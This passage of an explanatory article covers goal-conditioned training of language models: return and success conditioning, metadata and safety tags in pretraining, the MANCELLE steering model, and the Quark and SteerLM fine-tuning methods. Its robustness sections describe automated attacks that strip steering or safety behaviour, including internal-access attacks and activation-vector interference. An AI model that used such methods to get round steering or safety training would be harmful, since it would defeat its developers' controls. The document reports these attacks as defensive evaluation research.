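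In the other example, no target score makes the policy choose the good action reliably. The good action scores 1 with probability 0.99 and the bad one scores 1 with probability 0.01, but the recorded policy takes the good action only 1% of the time, so each action produces half of the successes. Conditioning on success raises the average score from about 0.02 to 0.5, which is a large gain but still well below the good action's average of 0.99.

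### Rare targets and good parts of different attempts

Return conditioning can fail on long tasks even when the task itself has no randomness. Brandfonbrener and colleagues describe a task with a good and a bad opening move. After the good one, the recorded policy picks the rewarding action, worth 1, only 10% of the time, but after the bad one it picks the rewarding action, worth 0.5, half of the time. A return of 5 then takes five rewarding actions in a row after the good opening, each with a 10% chance, or ten in a row after the bad one, each with a 50% chance. The second is almost 100 times as likely, so asking for a return of 5 favours the bad opening.

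Only returns above H/2 indicate the good opening, and they occur at most once in 10^(H/2) attempts. For a task with H = 20 steps, that is once in ten billion. Q-learning and related methods need far less data because they learn from individual steps. They can learn that the rewarding action is worth taking each time, even if no attempt in the data takes it every time.

A user can ask for a target that the data doesn't contain. Bayes' rule then gives no answer, because it would divide by a probability of zero. The result depends on how the network extrapolates. Brandfonbrener and colleagues found in one experiment that the network fell back on the recorded policy's usual behaviour.

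That experiment tested stitching, or joining good parts of different attempts. For example, two sets of recorded journeys might pass through the same junction. Travellers from the south sometimes reach it but always turn the wrong way, while travellers from the west always turn the right way. The best journey from the south combines the first half of a southern record with the second half of a western one. Q-learning can find this route because it passes the value of the correct turn back to the road from the south. Return conditioning can't, because no recorded journey from the south succeeded.

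Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested two versions of this problem, using a simulated point moving around a wall. In the easier version, most journeys from the start already led to the useful region. A simple network that was given only the current position and the target return did almost as well as the value-based methods, by following the usual behaviour until it reached a place where the target was informative. The Decision Transformer failed completely. Its input included the whole journey so far, and every recorded journey from that start continued to the wrong place. In the harder version, extra journeys led away from the useful region, and the simple network failed too. One of the two value-based methods also did poorly there, so learning values doesn't guarantee stitching in practice.

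On standard benchmarks, value-based methods did better than return conditioning in most cases, especially in mazes where the recorded behaviour was erratic. Return conditioning did well on a pen-manipulation task with 25 human demonstrations, where the data was good but scarce. It is therefore a reasonable choice when most of the data is fairly good.

### What success conditioning optimises

Success conditioning is the pass/fail version of this approach: it imitates the actions that a policy took in the attempts that succeeded. Russo asked which optimisation problem it solves. Write π₀ for the recorded policy, Q(s, a) for the probability of success after action a in situation s, and V(s) for the average of Q over the actions that π₀ takes. The advantage A(s, a) is Q(s, a) − V(s). Bayes' rule then gives the new policy:

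π₊(a|s) = π₀(a|s) × Q(s, a)/V(s) = π₀(a|s) × (1 + A(s, a)/V(s))

An action that succeeds 20% more often than average becomes 20% more likely.

Russo proves that π₊ solves a trust-region problem. Such a problem looks for the policy with the greatest estimated gain among those that stay within a set distance of the old one. The estimate takes the situations that the old policy visits and averages the advantage of the new policy's actions there. Distance is the chi-squared divergence:

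χ²(π‖π₀) = Σ π₀(a|s) × (π(a|s)/π₀(a|s) − 1)²

In most trust-region methods, the developer chooses the limit on this distance. Here the data sets it, through a quantity Russo calls action-influence:

I(s) = Σ π₀(a|s) × (A(s, a)/V(s))²

Action-influence measures how much the choice of action changes the chance of success, relative to the average chance. It is zero if all the actions the policy takes work equally well, or if the policy always takes the same action. Both the distance and the limit are totals over situations, weighted by how often each one occurs in successful attempts.

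The relative improvement, the chi-squared change in the policy and the action-influence are equal in every situation. The formula for π₊ gives π₊/π₀ − 1 = A/V, and substituting this into the chi-squared formula gives the formula for action-influence. The improvement is the average advantage over the actions of π₊, which equals the average of A + A²/V under π₀. Advantages average to zero under π₀, so only the average of A²/V remains, and dividing it by V gives the action-influence.

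This explains why conditioning barely helped with the two levers that succeed with probabilities 0.495 and 0.505. A/V is −0.01 for one lever and +0.01 for the other, so the action-influence is 0.0001. The success rate therefore rises by only a relative 0.01%, from 0.5 to 0.50005, as found earlier. In the example with three continuations, the actions differ much more, and the action-influence is 0.39. Conditioning therefore raises the success rate from 0.43 to 0.43 × 1.39 ≈ 0.60, which also matches the earlier result.

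Exact success conditioning can't lower the success rate in any situation. When it fails to help, it leaves the policy almost unchanged. Developers can check for this without collecting new attempts by running the old and new models on existing successful attempts and calculating the chi-squared divergence between their next-action probabilities. A value near zero means the training achieved little. These guarantees assume a perfectly fitted model, so they don't cover errors from limited data or training.

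The chi-squared limit also makes the method cautious about rare actions. Suppose the recorded policy takes an action with probability δ, where δ is one in a million. Under a fixed chi-squared limit, the highest probability the new policy can give that action scales as √δ, or about 0.1%. Under a limit on KL(π‖π₀), it scales as 1/log(1/δ), or about 7%. Both figures leave out constant factors. A policy within the chi-squared limit can still concentrate on one action if the recorded policy took it often.

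### Thresholds that are too high

The guarantee still holds in the example where a request for 1 cut the average from 0.5 to 0.01, because the chance of scoring exactly 1 rose from 0.005 to 0.01. The guarantee applies only to what the label measures, which in this case was scoring exactly 1 rather than the average. Russo traces the failures that Paster and Brandfonbrener described to this kind of mismatch between the definition of success and the real objective.

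One way to avoid the mismatch is to treat a score between 0 and 1 as a probability. An attempt that scores 0.7 is labelled "success" with probability 0.7, and the label is drawn once and kept. The success rate then equals the average score, so the guarantee applies to the average score. In the same example, this labelling makes the model choose the sure payment 99% of the time and earn about 0.98.

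Developers more often set a threshold and count every attempt above it as a success. The top bin of a quality label works this way, as does training on only the best-scoring 10% of records. Russo shows that the ratio of the gain from a threshold to the gain from probability labels is the product of two factors. One is the square root of the ratio of the two action-influences, which measures how much more sharply the threshold separates the actions. The other is the correlation between the advantages under the threshold and the true advantages. A threshold gives the larger gain if the sharper separation more than makes up for the imperfect correlation.

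He illustrates this with 100 levers that the recorded policy pulls equally often. One lever has an average reward of 0.9, with rewards clustered near that value. The other 99 average 0.5, but their rewards pile up near 0 and 1. The table compares the special lever with a typical one of the 99, using Beta(18, 2) for the special lever, as Russo does, and Beta(0.5, 0.5), the middle of his range, for the other:

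| What counts as success | Special lever succeeds | Typical lever succeeds | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability equal to the reward | 90% | 50% | 1.8 |
| Reward above 0.80 | 92% | 30% | 3.1 |
| Reward above 0.90 | 58% | 20% | 2.8 |
| Reward above 0.95 | 25% | 14% | 1.7 |
| Reward above 0.99 | 1.5% | 6.4% | 0.24 |

Conditioning multiplies the odds of choosing the special lever over the typical one by the ratio in the last column. A threshold of 0.80 therefore works considerably better than probability labels. By 0.99 the order has reversed, because the erratic levers reach extreme rewards more often than the reliable one. At that point, the new policy has a lower average reward than the recorded one.

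### What changes when the actions are tokens

A single response has no counterpart to the gambling game's lucky transitions, because the text so far and the chosen token fully determine the next state. If the score depends only on the prompt and the finished text, Paster and colleagues' condition holds automatically, and ε is zero in Brandfonbrener and colleagues' theorem. That theorem allows random starting situations, so prompts can still vary at random.

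Russo draws a practical consequence for fine-tuning on successful outputs. In a random environment, successful attempts pass through situations they reached partly by luck. A model that imitates the actions can't recreate the luck, so it ends up in situations its training prepared it for poorly. In text, a perfectly conditioned model reaches the same situations as the successful attempts by itself. A fitted model's success rate therefore differs from the ideal by at most √(Δ/2), where Δ is its excess prediction loss over a whole successful response. With an excess of 0.02, the success rate is within 10 percentage points of the ideal.

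Determinism also explains why tilting the distribution over whole texts and training a policy with a KL penalty lead to the same distribution. In a random environment they would differ, because tilting would also change the environment's transition probabilities.

The other conditions still matter. If the base model got each step of a 20-step derivation right half the time, only about one sample in a million would be fully correct, so a label for fully correct derivations would have very few examples. The best achievable score also varies by prompt, so a target that suits an easy question may lie outside the data for a hard one. Even a model that fits the data perfectly matches only the average quality of the responses with a given label, which Li and colleagues call the "bounded-learning effect".

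Stitching works differently in text because two essays can't reach the same situation by different routes, since the situation is the whole text so far. No method can therefore join one essay's strong opening to another's strong ending exactly at a shared situation. A model can still learn from separate examples what makes openings and endings good, but whether it combines them on request depends on how well it generalises. This applies to value-based methods too.

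Results on short replies are consistent with this. *On the Effectiveness of Offline RL for Dialogue Response Generation* (2023) tested several methods on three datasets of task-oriented dialogue, scoring each reply by its similarity to a human-written one. The methods improved on ordinary training by about 5%. With all the data available, the Decision Transformer performed about as well as a model fine-tuned only on the top-scoring replies, and the paper calls it a practical choice. The experiments covered one reply at a time, so they don't show how the methods compare when the reward depends on several turns.

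### How raters can reward luck

Chance matters again if the same text can receive different scores. Noisy ratings alone do no harm. In the example with three continuations, readers disagreed about all of them, yet conditioning on a positive rating still favoured the continuations that readers liked more often. Russo's bandit suggests that noisy scores become harmful when combined with a high threshold. The following example extends his argument to text and is not an experimental result.

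Suppose a base model writes two kinds of answer equally often. Solid answers have an average rating of 7 out of 10, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Divisive answers average 6, with a standard deviation of 2, because some raters love them and others don't. If the ratings follow bell curves and a developer labels the top 10% "excellent", the cutoff is about 7.9, and divisive answers make up 84% of those above it. A model asked for an excellent answer would mostly write divisive ones, even though raters like them less on average.

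Averaging several ratings before applying the cutoff reduces the problem. With four independent ratings per answer, the divisive share of the top 10% falls to about 47%, and with sixteen, to about 7%. A lower cutoff also helps. If the developer labels the top half instead, with one rating per answer, most answers above the cutoff are solid ones.

A reward model that always gives the same text the same score removes this kind of chance. But its errors remain, and a high threshold will select texts that it overrates. Unlike the effects of chance, these errors would not show up if the same text were scored again.

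### Users and tools as sources of chance

In a conversation, the user's replies are part of the environment. Paster and colleagues include conversation among tasks with random outcomes, and they expect other agents to be the greatest source of randomness in the real world. Their argument applies directly to assistants, though they didn't test it on language models.

A support assistant's conversations might score 10 if the first reply solves the problem, 8 if the assistant asks a question first and then solves it, and 0 if it gives the wrong advice. If guessing works 30% of the time and asking always works, guessing averages 3 and asking averages 8. But every 10 in the records comes from a lucky guess, so a model asked for a 10 will guess every time, just as the player in the earlier example chose the 1% chance of a full point over a certain 0.99. A target of 8 would make the model ask first,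 but in real data the right target would vary from one conversation to the next.

Tools add chance in a similar way, since a search may return different pages or a service may be down. But mixed results on the same task don't prove that tools were responsible. *Divergent Paths* (Gill, Gogia and Guzmán, 2026) studied language-model agents on tasks where the same starting point led to both successes and failures. Each model ran each task 50 times, and classifiers were trained to predict the outcome from the agent's actions and the responses it received. The best classifier had an AUROC of 0.95, meaning it ranked a successful run above a failed one 95% of the time. The course of a run therefore usually reveals how it will end, but this result doesn't show how much of the difference came from the agent's choices, which conditioning can exploit, and how much came from the responses, which conditioning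 can't control.

Small samples can produce lucky labels too, even in plain text. A derivation may contain a wrong step and still reach the right answer because a later step happens to correct it. If the wrong step appears only once in the data, its label makes it look good. *When Denser Credit Is Not Enough* (2026) describes this problem in reinforcement learning for agents that carry out long tasks. As an agent improves, it recovers from more of its mistakes, so a poor action tried once is more likely to end in success. The paper uses the overall success rate, which rose from 0.125 to 0.88 over 150 training steps, as a rough measure of this risk. The measure is indirect because many of those successes will have followed good actions. To reduce the risk, the paper gives less weight to actions with few examples.

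The clearest evidence that chance tool results can mislead language models comes from notes agents write to themselves. In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) gave 11 models a choice between two tools with known records. The better tool succeeded 80–93% of the time and the worse one 50–70%. Each model first wrote a lesson from one previous run. A new session of the same model then read the lesson along with the full record and chose a tool. When the better tool had failed by chance, sessions that read the lesson chose the worse tool in 11.6% of cases, compared with 0.4% for sessions that read an irrelevant note instead.

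Most of the effect came from tasks where the record didn't include the fact that failures were independent, so a recent failure could reasonably suggest a lasting fault. The effect was smaller when the record included this fact. Lucky successes of the worse tool had no detectable effect, although those are the cases that cause return conditioning to fail. The experiment therefore supports the general concern about learning from single outcomes more than the specific prediction about asking for high scores. Using one instruction for both successes and failures, and allowing the model to write that nothing needed to change, cut the rate from 11.6% to 3.1%.

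For conditioning, the natural counterpart is to label a choice by its average result. A developer could use simulated users to continue a conversation several times from the same reply, or rerun the same plan with fresh tool calls, and use the mean score as the goal signal. This applies the idea behind ESPER to text. Each label takes several runs instead of one, and the averages are only as realistic as the simulated users and tools.

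## How are goal labels built into pretraining?

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of a language model's training, when it learns to predict text from a very large collection. To add goal labels at this stage, developers need one for every document or passage, far too many to write by hand. Some labels come with the text, such as a web address or a star rating. Others come from software, such as a classifier that scores each sentence for toxicity. In both cases the label describes text that already exists, so the method is a form of hindsight relabelling.

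### CTRL's control codes

Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) trained CTRL on 140 GB of text from known sources, including Wikipedia, Project Gutenberg books, Amazon reviews, news and 45 Reddit forums. They gave each source a control code, their name for a control token, a special symbol placed in the text to signal a goal.

They cut the text into sequences of 256 or 512 tokens and put the source's code at the front of each one, so even a passage from the middle of a novel began with the code for books. More specific codes, such as a review's rating or a page's web address, went in where they applied, often at the start of a document. Training used the ordinary next-token loss, with the code c added to the context:

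L = −Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁, c)

Given the opening words "A knife", the model wrote a frightening scene under the horror code and a product review under the reviews code. Adding a rating of 1 after the reviews code made the review hostile, and a rating of 5 made it enthusiastic. Web addresses gave finer control, even when they were made up. When Keskar and colleagues invented a CNN address about a US president meeting the British prime minister, the year in the address determined whether the story was about George W. Bush, Barack Obama or Donald Trump. The model could also continue a French opening in French under the code for a politics forum, although Keskar and colleagues found no such examples in the training data.

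Because the model learns p(x|c), Bayes' rule can also run in the other direction and estimate which source a text resembles:

p(c|x) ∝ p(x|c) p(c)

When ranking the likely sources of a text, Keskar and colleagues treated all sources as equally likely in advance, because the largest ones otherwise dominated. The rankings were sensitive to small changes to the text. The top three sources for "Global warming is a lie." included Reddit's conspiracy forum, but it dropped out when they removed the full stop. They stress that the ranking measures how closely a text resembles each source, not whether the text is true.

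Most of CTRL's codes identify a text's source, and only a few, such as ratings, record a judgement about the text, so a user who wants polite text has to find a source that tends to be polite. *Topical Language Generation using Transformers* (2021) objects that building a dataset with the desired features and training a large model on it from scratch takes a lot of effort. Keskar and colleagues supported their claims about control with sample outputs. They did not measure how often the codes worked, but later comparative tests did.

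### Good and bad tokens

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, used labels that judge the text. Software made the judgements, standing in for human preferences, on three tasks:

- Avoiding toxicity. A classifier estimates the probability that a sentence is toxic.
- Avoiding personal information. A detector counts items such as names, email addresses and phone numbers per character.
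- Following PEP 8, the style guide for the programming language Python. A checker counts violations per character.

Korbak and colleagues' method, conditional training, splits each document into sentences, or into lines for code. It scores every segment and places a "good" token before those that reach a threshold and a "bad" token before the rest. In a comment made up of a polite sentence, an insult and another polite sentence, the segments would be labelled good, bad and good. They found that this worked substantially better than labelling whole documents. To generate text, they give the model the good token first.

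One study compared conditional training with ordinary pretraining and four other ways of using the same scores. All models had 124 million parameters and trained on 3.32 billion tokens.

| Objective | What it does with low-scoring text | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional training | Keeps it, marked with the bad token | No other objective beat it on both unwanted text and general ability, on any task |
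| Filtering | Drops documents with a low average score and repeats the others | Little unwanted text, but the largest loss of ability on two tasks |
| Unlikelihood training | Makes its tokens less probable | Large improvement on toxicity, slight on the other two tasks |
| Reward-weighted regression | Gives it less weight, in proportion to exp(reward/β) | Slight improvement, with a significant loss of ability |
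| Advantage-weighted regression | As above, but first subtracts the reward the model expects | Much the same as reward-weighted regression |

General ability here means closeness to the outputs of GPT-3, a much larger model, measured by KL divergence. The average toxicity of samples was 0.0141 with ordinary pretraining and 0.0011 with conditional training, where it was still falling when training ended. Code style was the only area where filtering did better than conditional training, and the difference was slight.

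Filtering and conditional training target roughly the same distribution, but conditional training also lets the model learn grammar and facts from low-scoring text. Reward-weighted regression fits the model to training data weighted by reward. Unwanted text therefore remains in the target distribution unless the temperature β is small, but a small β concentrates training on a few segments.

Conditional training roughly matched ordinary pretraining on language understanding but did worse at writing working programs, where filtering and both regression methods equalled or beat it. Its samples were also somewhat less varied. Korbak and colleagues then ran ten rounds of automated attacks, in which another model searched for prompts that drew out unwanted text. On toxicity and personal information, conditional training stayed up to ten times better than ordinary pretraining. But every model's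 score worsened from round to round without levelling off.

### Labels from the start or only at the end

Developers usually pretrain a model on unlabelled text and introduce feedback during fine-tuning. Korbak and colleagues compared this with labelling the text from the start of pretraining. They took ordinary models trained on 50% or 90% of the text and used feedback only for the rest. Models trained with labels from the start produced 0.0013 detected items of personal information per character, compared with 0.0018 when feedback began halfway and 0.0023 when it began in the last tenth. Korbak and colleagues describe aligning the model during pretraining as two to three times more effective than late fine-tuning, though these figures give a factor of about 1.8. The difference was clearer under attack, where the model with labels from the start took ten rounds to reach the score that a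 fine-tuned model reached after one.

Since the total amount of text was fixed, the models with labels from the start also saw at least twice as much labelled text. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether early labels are better than the same number of late ones, and Korbak and colleagues link the result to the quantity of feedback. They also left out reinforcement learning with a KL penalty because their attempts at it did not perform as well as supervised fine-tuning. The comparison therefore doesn't cover the most common way of training on human feedback.

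Scoring the text takes little compute compared with pretraining, since the scoring model can be much smaller than the one being trained. Labeling all the data may not be necessary either. Korbak and colleagues point to Google's PaLM 2, whose developers got good results on toxicity with control tokens in only a fraction of the data.

### Web addresses that speed up training

Labels can also help a model learn faster, even if nobody uses them to steer it later. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) introduces MeCo, a method that puts the domain name of each document's source before the text for the first 90% of training and removes it for the last 10%. The domain name is part of the model's input, but the model isn't trained to predict it.

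A MeCo model with 1.6 billion parameters, trained on 160 billion tokens, averaged 56.7% on ten benchmarks. An ordinary model trained on the same data averaged 55.7% and needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%. Gao and colleagues also found gains in models from 600 million to 8 billion parameters, though they trained each model only once. The final stage without labels was essential, because a model trained only on labelled text averaged 50.3% when tested without labels.

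The domain names also worked as goal signals, including invented ones:

- On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, MeCo scored 54.7% with no domain name and no worked examples in the prompt. Adding the domain of a trivia site raised this to 60.9%, and adding that of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts, lowered it to 53.6%.
- Across all ten benchmarks, invented domains chosen to suit each test raised MeCo's average from 56.7% to 57.2%, but the ordinary model's only from 55.7% to 55.8%.
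- Starting from Wikipedia's domain made MeCo's samples several times less toxic than the ordinary model's samples with no domain. It made the ordinary model's samples less toxic too, but by a smaller amount.

Replacing every domain name with a random string gave the same 56.7% average, so a label can speed up learning just by grouping documents from the same source. Steering also requires the labels to have meaning, because nobody can invent a meaningful new label if the existing ones are random strings. Gao and colleagues suggest that the model may learn to favour useful sources or organise what it learns more clearly, but they don't know which.

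### Which labels help?

In November 2025, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond URLs*, compared several kinds of label on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. They measured how soon each labelled run matched an ordinary run of 100 billion tokens:

| Label in front of the text | Possible values | Final benchmark average | Tokens needed to match the ordinary run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.7% | 100 billion |
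| Full web address | Almost one per page | 47.7% | 60 billion |
| Quality score, fine | About 26 | 47.3% | 60 billion |
| Topic and format, fine | Unlimited | 47.3% | 80 billion |
| Quality score, coarse | 3 | 46.6% | No speed-up |
| Topic and format, coarse | 576 | 46.7% | No speed-up |

Fan and colleagues conclude that labels must be fine-grained to help. Each pair in the table fits that conclusion, but the number of label values can't fully explain the benefit, since 26 quality scores helped and 576 combinations of topic and format did not. The 40% reduction in tokens equals a gain of only about one percentage point, because benchmark scores rise slowly late in training. Combining the web address with the fine-grained quality score gave no extra benefit by the end of training.

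Some of the gain doesn't require any information about the document. When Fan and colleagues put the same five meaningless tokens before every document, the average rose to 47.1%. The model apparently learned to record quality in these tokens, because it attended to them differently for good and bad documents. Placing the label after the document, so that the model had to predict it, also helped in some cases. Fine topic labels and coarse quality scores each reduced the tokens needed by about 20%. Fine quality scores did not, possibly because the model used too much of its capacity to predict them exactly.

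The labels that speed up training most may not give the most control over generation. According to Fan and colleagues, an earlier paper from the same group, *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), found that topic and format labels gave more control than domain names but did not speed up training. That paper also mixed in 10% unlabelled documents throughout training, instead of leaving them to the end as MeCo does, so that the model can be used without labels at any point in training. Gao and colleagues tried the same mixture and got 56.4%, slightly below MeCo's 56.7%.

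The benefit of labels also depends on how the model is tested. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) studied this in artificial languages, whose rules the researchers could specify exactly, and hid the labels in half of the training examples. Fan and colleagues cite it as evidence that the effect varies with prompt length.

Developers have since used such labels on a much larger scale. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a report by the AI company StepFun, describes a model with 196 billion parameters (11 billion active per token) trained on 17.2 trillion tokens. Each training example began with a readable line giving its type (such as code or book), language, subject area and source. For about the first 3.8 trillion tokens, the model also learned to predict this line. StepFun then kept the line in the input but stopped training the model to predict it,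 assuming that the model had already learned to use the information. StepFun's account of the labels includes no comparison with a run without them, so the report shows that the method is practical at this scale but not how much it helps.

### Tags for harmful text

A "good" token at the start of a text prompts the model for desirable output. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) instead taught a 1.7-billion-parameter model a warning tag to steer away from. They inserted the tag at a random 5% of positions in text that their classifiers had flagged as harmful, and never in other text.

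This turns the model into its own classifier. If it learns the pattern well, the probability it gives to the tag as the next token is about 0.05 times the probability that the current text is harmful. Safe Beam Search uses this number during generation. It works on several candidate texts at once:

1. Extend each candidate with several likely next tokens.
2. For each extended text, calculate the probability that the tag would come next.
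3. Discard the half with the highest tag probabilities.
4. Keep the most likely of the remaining texts and repeat.

The rule is relative, so it discards half of the candidates even if all are harmless, and keeps half even if all are harmful.

Maini and colleagues combined the tags with changes to the training data, then fine-tuned the models on ordinary mathematics problems, because even harmless fine-tuning can weaken safety training. After ordinary pretraining and this fine-tuning, 38.8% of harmful requests succeeded. Restricting pretraining to the safest text raised the rate to 43.8%. This suggests that a model benefits from seeing unwanted text if it is marked as unwanted, as Korbak and colleagues had argued. Adding rewritten versions of harmful text with explanations lowered the rate to 33.6%. Examples of refusals reduced it further to 25.1%, and texts on moral education to 20.0%. With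 the full method, which includes the tags, the rate was 8.4%.

They also report that a model pretrained with tags had a success rate of about 8%, compared with about 30% for a model given tags only in fine-tuning. However, the second model's pretraining also lacked the other data changes, so this comparison overstates the effect of introducing tags earlier. The drop from 20.0% to 8.4% is a better measure of what the tags and the search contribute.

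### Why context can outweigh a label

All of these labels are part of the same stream of text as everything else the model reads. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, explain the problem by considering a model with no label. If its training text comes from Wikipedia and Reddit, it has to guess the source f from the text so far:

p(next token | text) = Σ p(next token | text, f) × p(f | text)

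The sum is over the two sources. Whoever writes the text controls the last factor, and a few sentences in the style of Reddit can make the model write like Reddit.

A label in the text helps identify the source, but later sentences may outweigh it, because the model can use the label as just one piece of evidence. Suppose Wikipedia and Reddit text are equally common in training and labels are right 99% of the time. A Wikipedia label then gives odds of 99 to 1 for Wikipedia. If each sentence after the label is independent evidence and is five times as likely on Reddit as on Wikipedia, three sentences multiply the odds for Reddit by 125. The model should then assign Reddit a probability of 56%, rising to 86% after a fourth sentence.

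Perfectly accurate labels would avoid this calculation, but training would do little to make the model keep using them after the first few sentences. By then, the text itself usually reveals its source, so the label adds little to the model's predictions. The label also always matches the text in training, so the model isn't taught to follow the label when the two conflict.

### MANCELLE's separate channel

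Castillo and colleagues built MANCELLE, released in November 2026, to keep the goal signal separate from the text. They also wanted to avoid choosing a few labels in advance, since adding one later would require pretraining again.

Castillo and colleagues take their labels from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks down another model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They started with 65,536 features of Google's Gemma 3 model and kept 16,261 that were clear and neither too rare nor too common. They then grouped similar features and selected 844 units, each with a description in words, that together cover the training text well.

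Training works as follows:

1. They divide each document into segments of about 256 tokens and determine which units are active in each.
2. A signal for the segment lists some active units as positive and some inactive ones as negative. Units not on the list are left open.
3. An encoder, a separate network as deep and wide as the one that writes, turns the list into internal representations.
4. The writing network reads these while predicting the segment. Information flows only in this direction, so the text can't change the representations.

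The signal describes text that the model hasn't written yet, so it contains information that the earlier text doesn't. Castillo and colleagues increase this advantage by splicing the training text, which makes the earlier text less useful for predicting what comes next. The signal therefore remains useful throughout the document, which addresses the second weakness of ordinary labels. A separate channel alone wouldn't be enough, because a model can ignore any input that doesn't improve its predictions.

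In normal use nobody supplies a description of the next segment, so the model predicts its own. An extra output estimates which units will be active next, and the encoder receives a selection of the highest and lowest estimates. In the formula above, this makes guessing f a separate step that a user can override. To steer the model, the user blends a target signal with the predicted one before each segment. The target can come from example texts with and without the desired concept, or from a one-sentence description. Matching descriptions by similarity alone worked poorly, so Castillo and colleagues trained a correction that raised the match with example-based targets from 0.03 to 0.41 (1 is a perfect match).

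### How well the steering works

Castillo and colleagues tested a 3-billion-parameter version, MANCELLE-3B, on 100 concepts from the AxBench benchmark. A language model rated how strongly each reply expressed the concept, from 0 to 2, and also judged the reply's fluency and whether it followed the instruction. They compared MANCELLE-3B with Pythia-2.8B, which has a similar size and training budget, and with Qwen2.5-3B and SmolLM3-3B, which each trained on more than 10 trillion tokens, while MANCELLE trained on 500 billion.

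MANCELLE expressed the concepts more strongly than Pythia did with prompting, activation steering or a small fine-tuning run for each concept. It was about as strong as prompting on Qwen and SmolLM3, but its replies were lower quality. A version of Pythia fine-tuned on MANCELLE's own steering examples, with the concept written as an instruction, steered more strongly than MANCELLE. Another version, trained to use a list of MANCELLE's units in the prompt, steered less strongly.

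The main advantage appeared under attack. For 50 concepts, automated systems added material to the user's request to remove the concept while keeping the reply fluent. One attack searched for effective wording using only the model's replies. Another had access to the model's internal calculations and adjusted the added input directly. The table gives the share of each method's original concept score that remained:

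| Model and steering method | After the wording search | After attacks with internal access |
|---|---|---|
| MANCELLE-3B, target from examples | 92% | 81–91% |
| MANCELLE-3B, target from a description | 88% | 81–92% |
| Pythia, fine-tuned on steering instructions | 85% | 33–42% |
| Pythia, fine-tuned on lists of units | 73% | 33–42% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, prompting | 26% | About half or less |
| SmolLM3-3B, prompting | 19% | About half or less |

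The separate channel explains only part of the gap between 92% and 26%. The fine-tuned Pythia has no such channel and still kept 85%, so practice at following steering instructions may account for much of the resistance to the wording search. The channel mattered more against stronger attacks. An attacker that Castillo and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning removed 2 of 37 concepts from MANCELLE when targets were based on examples and 1 of 33 when they were based on descriptions, compared with 21 of 47 from the Pythia fine-tuned on instructions.

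A smaller experiment isolates the design better, because Castillo and colleagues trained a 412-million-parameter MANCELLE and an ordinary model of almost the same size with the same data and recipe. After the attacks, the smaller MANCELLE scored between 1.25 and 1.50 out of 2 on expressing the concept, and the ordinary model scored at most 0.83. All of these tests measure whether the reply still expresses a chosen concept, whereas Maini and colleagues' tests measure whether a model refuses harmful requests.

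### What MANCELLE costs and where it fails

MANCELLE-3B does somewhat worse than the fine-tuned Pythia on most general benchmarks and much worse than the models with more training:

| Benchmark | MANCELLE-3B | Pythia-2.8B | Qwen2.5-3B | SmolLM3-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 35.0% | 38.6% | 57.0% | 57.6% |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 55.0% | 59.6% | 85.2% | 88.6% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 14.0% | 15.2% | 68.9% | 67.7% |

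Castillo and colleagues attribute MANCELLE's gap with Pythia to training on the same 54 billion tokens nearly ten times. They repeated the data because labelling takes a lot of computation and storage. Finding the active units for those tokens took 5–10% of the computing budget, and the compressed dataset takes up 2.7 terabytes. Labelling enough text to avoid repetition would take about half as much computation as the pretraining itself. MeCo's domain names can be obtained without this computation.

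The separate channel also doesn't prevent every attack. The text can't change the encoder's representations, but it influences the model's predictions of its next features, which then go into the encoder. An attacker might exploit this, although Castillo and colleagues expect that to require access to the model's internals. An attacker with that access could interfere more directly by adding vectors to the model's internal activity, which weakened MANCELLE's steering about as much as it weakened other methods. An attack that could also change a set of internal vectors that feed into 14 of the model's layers removed most of the steering.

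## How is a model fine-tuned to aim for a score or for good feedback?

Fine-tuning continues a language model's training on a smaller, more specific set of examples. In pretraining, the good and bad tokens label existing text, but in fine-tuning developers can also label the model's own responses. The model can then learn from these labels to write better responses.

### Quark's loop

Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *Quark*, built a training loop on this idea. It needs a pretrained model, a set of prompts and a function that scores responses:

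1. The model writes a response to each prompt, and the function scores it.
2. The response joins a pool of all the responses so far. The algorithm sorts the pool by score and divides it into equally full groups, or quantiles. Most of the experiments used five.
3. Each quantile has its own token. The model trains on every quantile, learning to predict a response from the prompt with the quantile's token in front.
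4. The model writes new responses with the top token in front, and the loop returns to step 2.

After training, users always supply the top token.

Because responses are sorted relative to each other, the score needed for the top token rises during training. Suppose the pool holds 1,000 responses and the best 200 score above 0.8. If the next round adds 1,000 more and 500 of those score above 0.8, the pool has 700 responses above 0.8 but the top fifth holds only 400, so the cutoff goes up. Repeated conditioning moves the model towards maximising the score. Quark limits how far the model drifts from the original with a KL penalty, which compares the two models' next-token distributions at every token.

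In Lu and colleagues' Quark, the idea of putting a reward in the input comes from the Decision Transformer, and the learned token comes from CTRL. Unlike those two methods, Quark collects new samples during training. It also treats a whole response as one action, so it needs no return-to-go (the sum of the rewards still to come).

The Quark paper tested the method on GPT-2 large with prompts that tend to draw out toxic text. On a toxicity scale from 0 to 1, the most toxic of 25 continuations per prompt averaged 0.527 for the original model, 0.218 after training with PPO and 0.196 after Quark. Quark's text was also slightly more fluent than PPO's, as measured by how well a larger model could predict it. But human raters judged each method's text less toxic than the other's in 12% of comparisons on these prompts. On story-writing prompts, which neither method had trained on, they judged Quark's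 text less toxic in 15% of comparisons and PPO's in 8%.

### SteerLM's attribute scores

Quark's tokens rank responses on a single scale and mean nothing to a reader. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *SteerLM*, used a line of readable scores instead, such as "quality:6,toxicity:0,humor:9". Each score runs from 0 to 9, and there are seven attributes. The training has four steps:

1. Train a model on human ratings to predict a response's attribute scores.
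2. Use it to label a larger collection of conversations, including ones that nobody has rated.
3. Fine-tune a language model to produce each response from the prompt and the scores.
4. Sample new responses with quality set to 9, label them with the scores they actually get, and fine-tune again.

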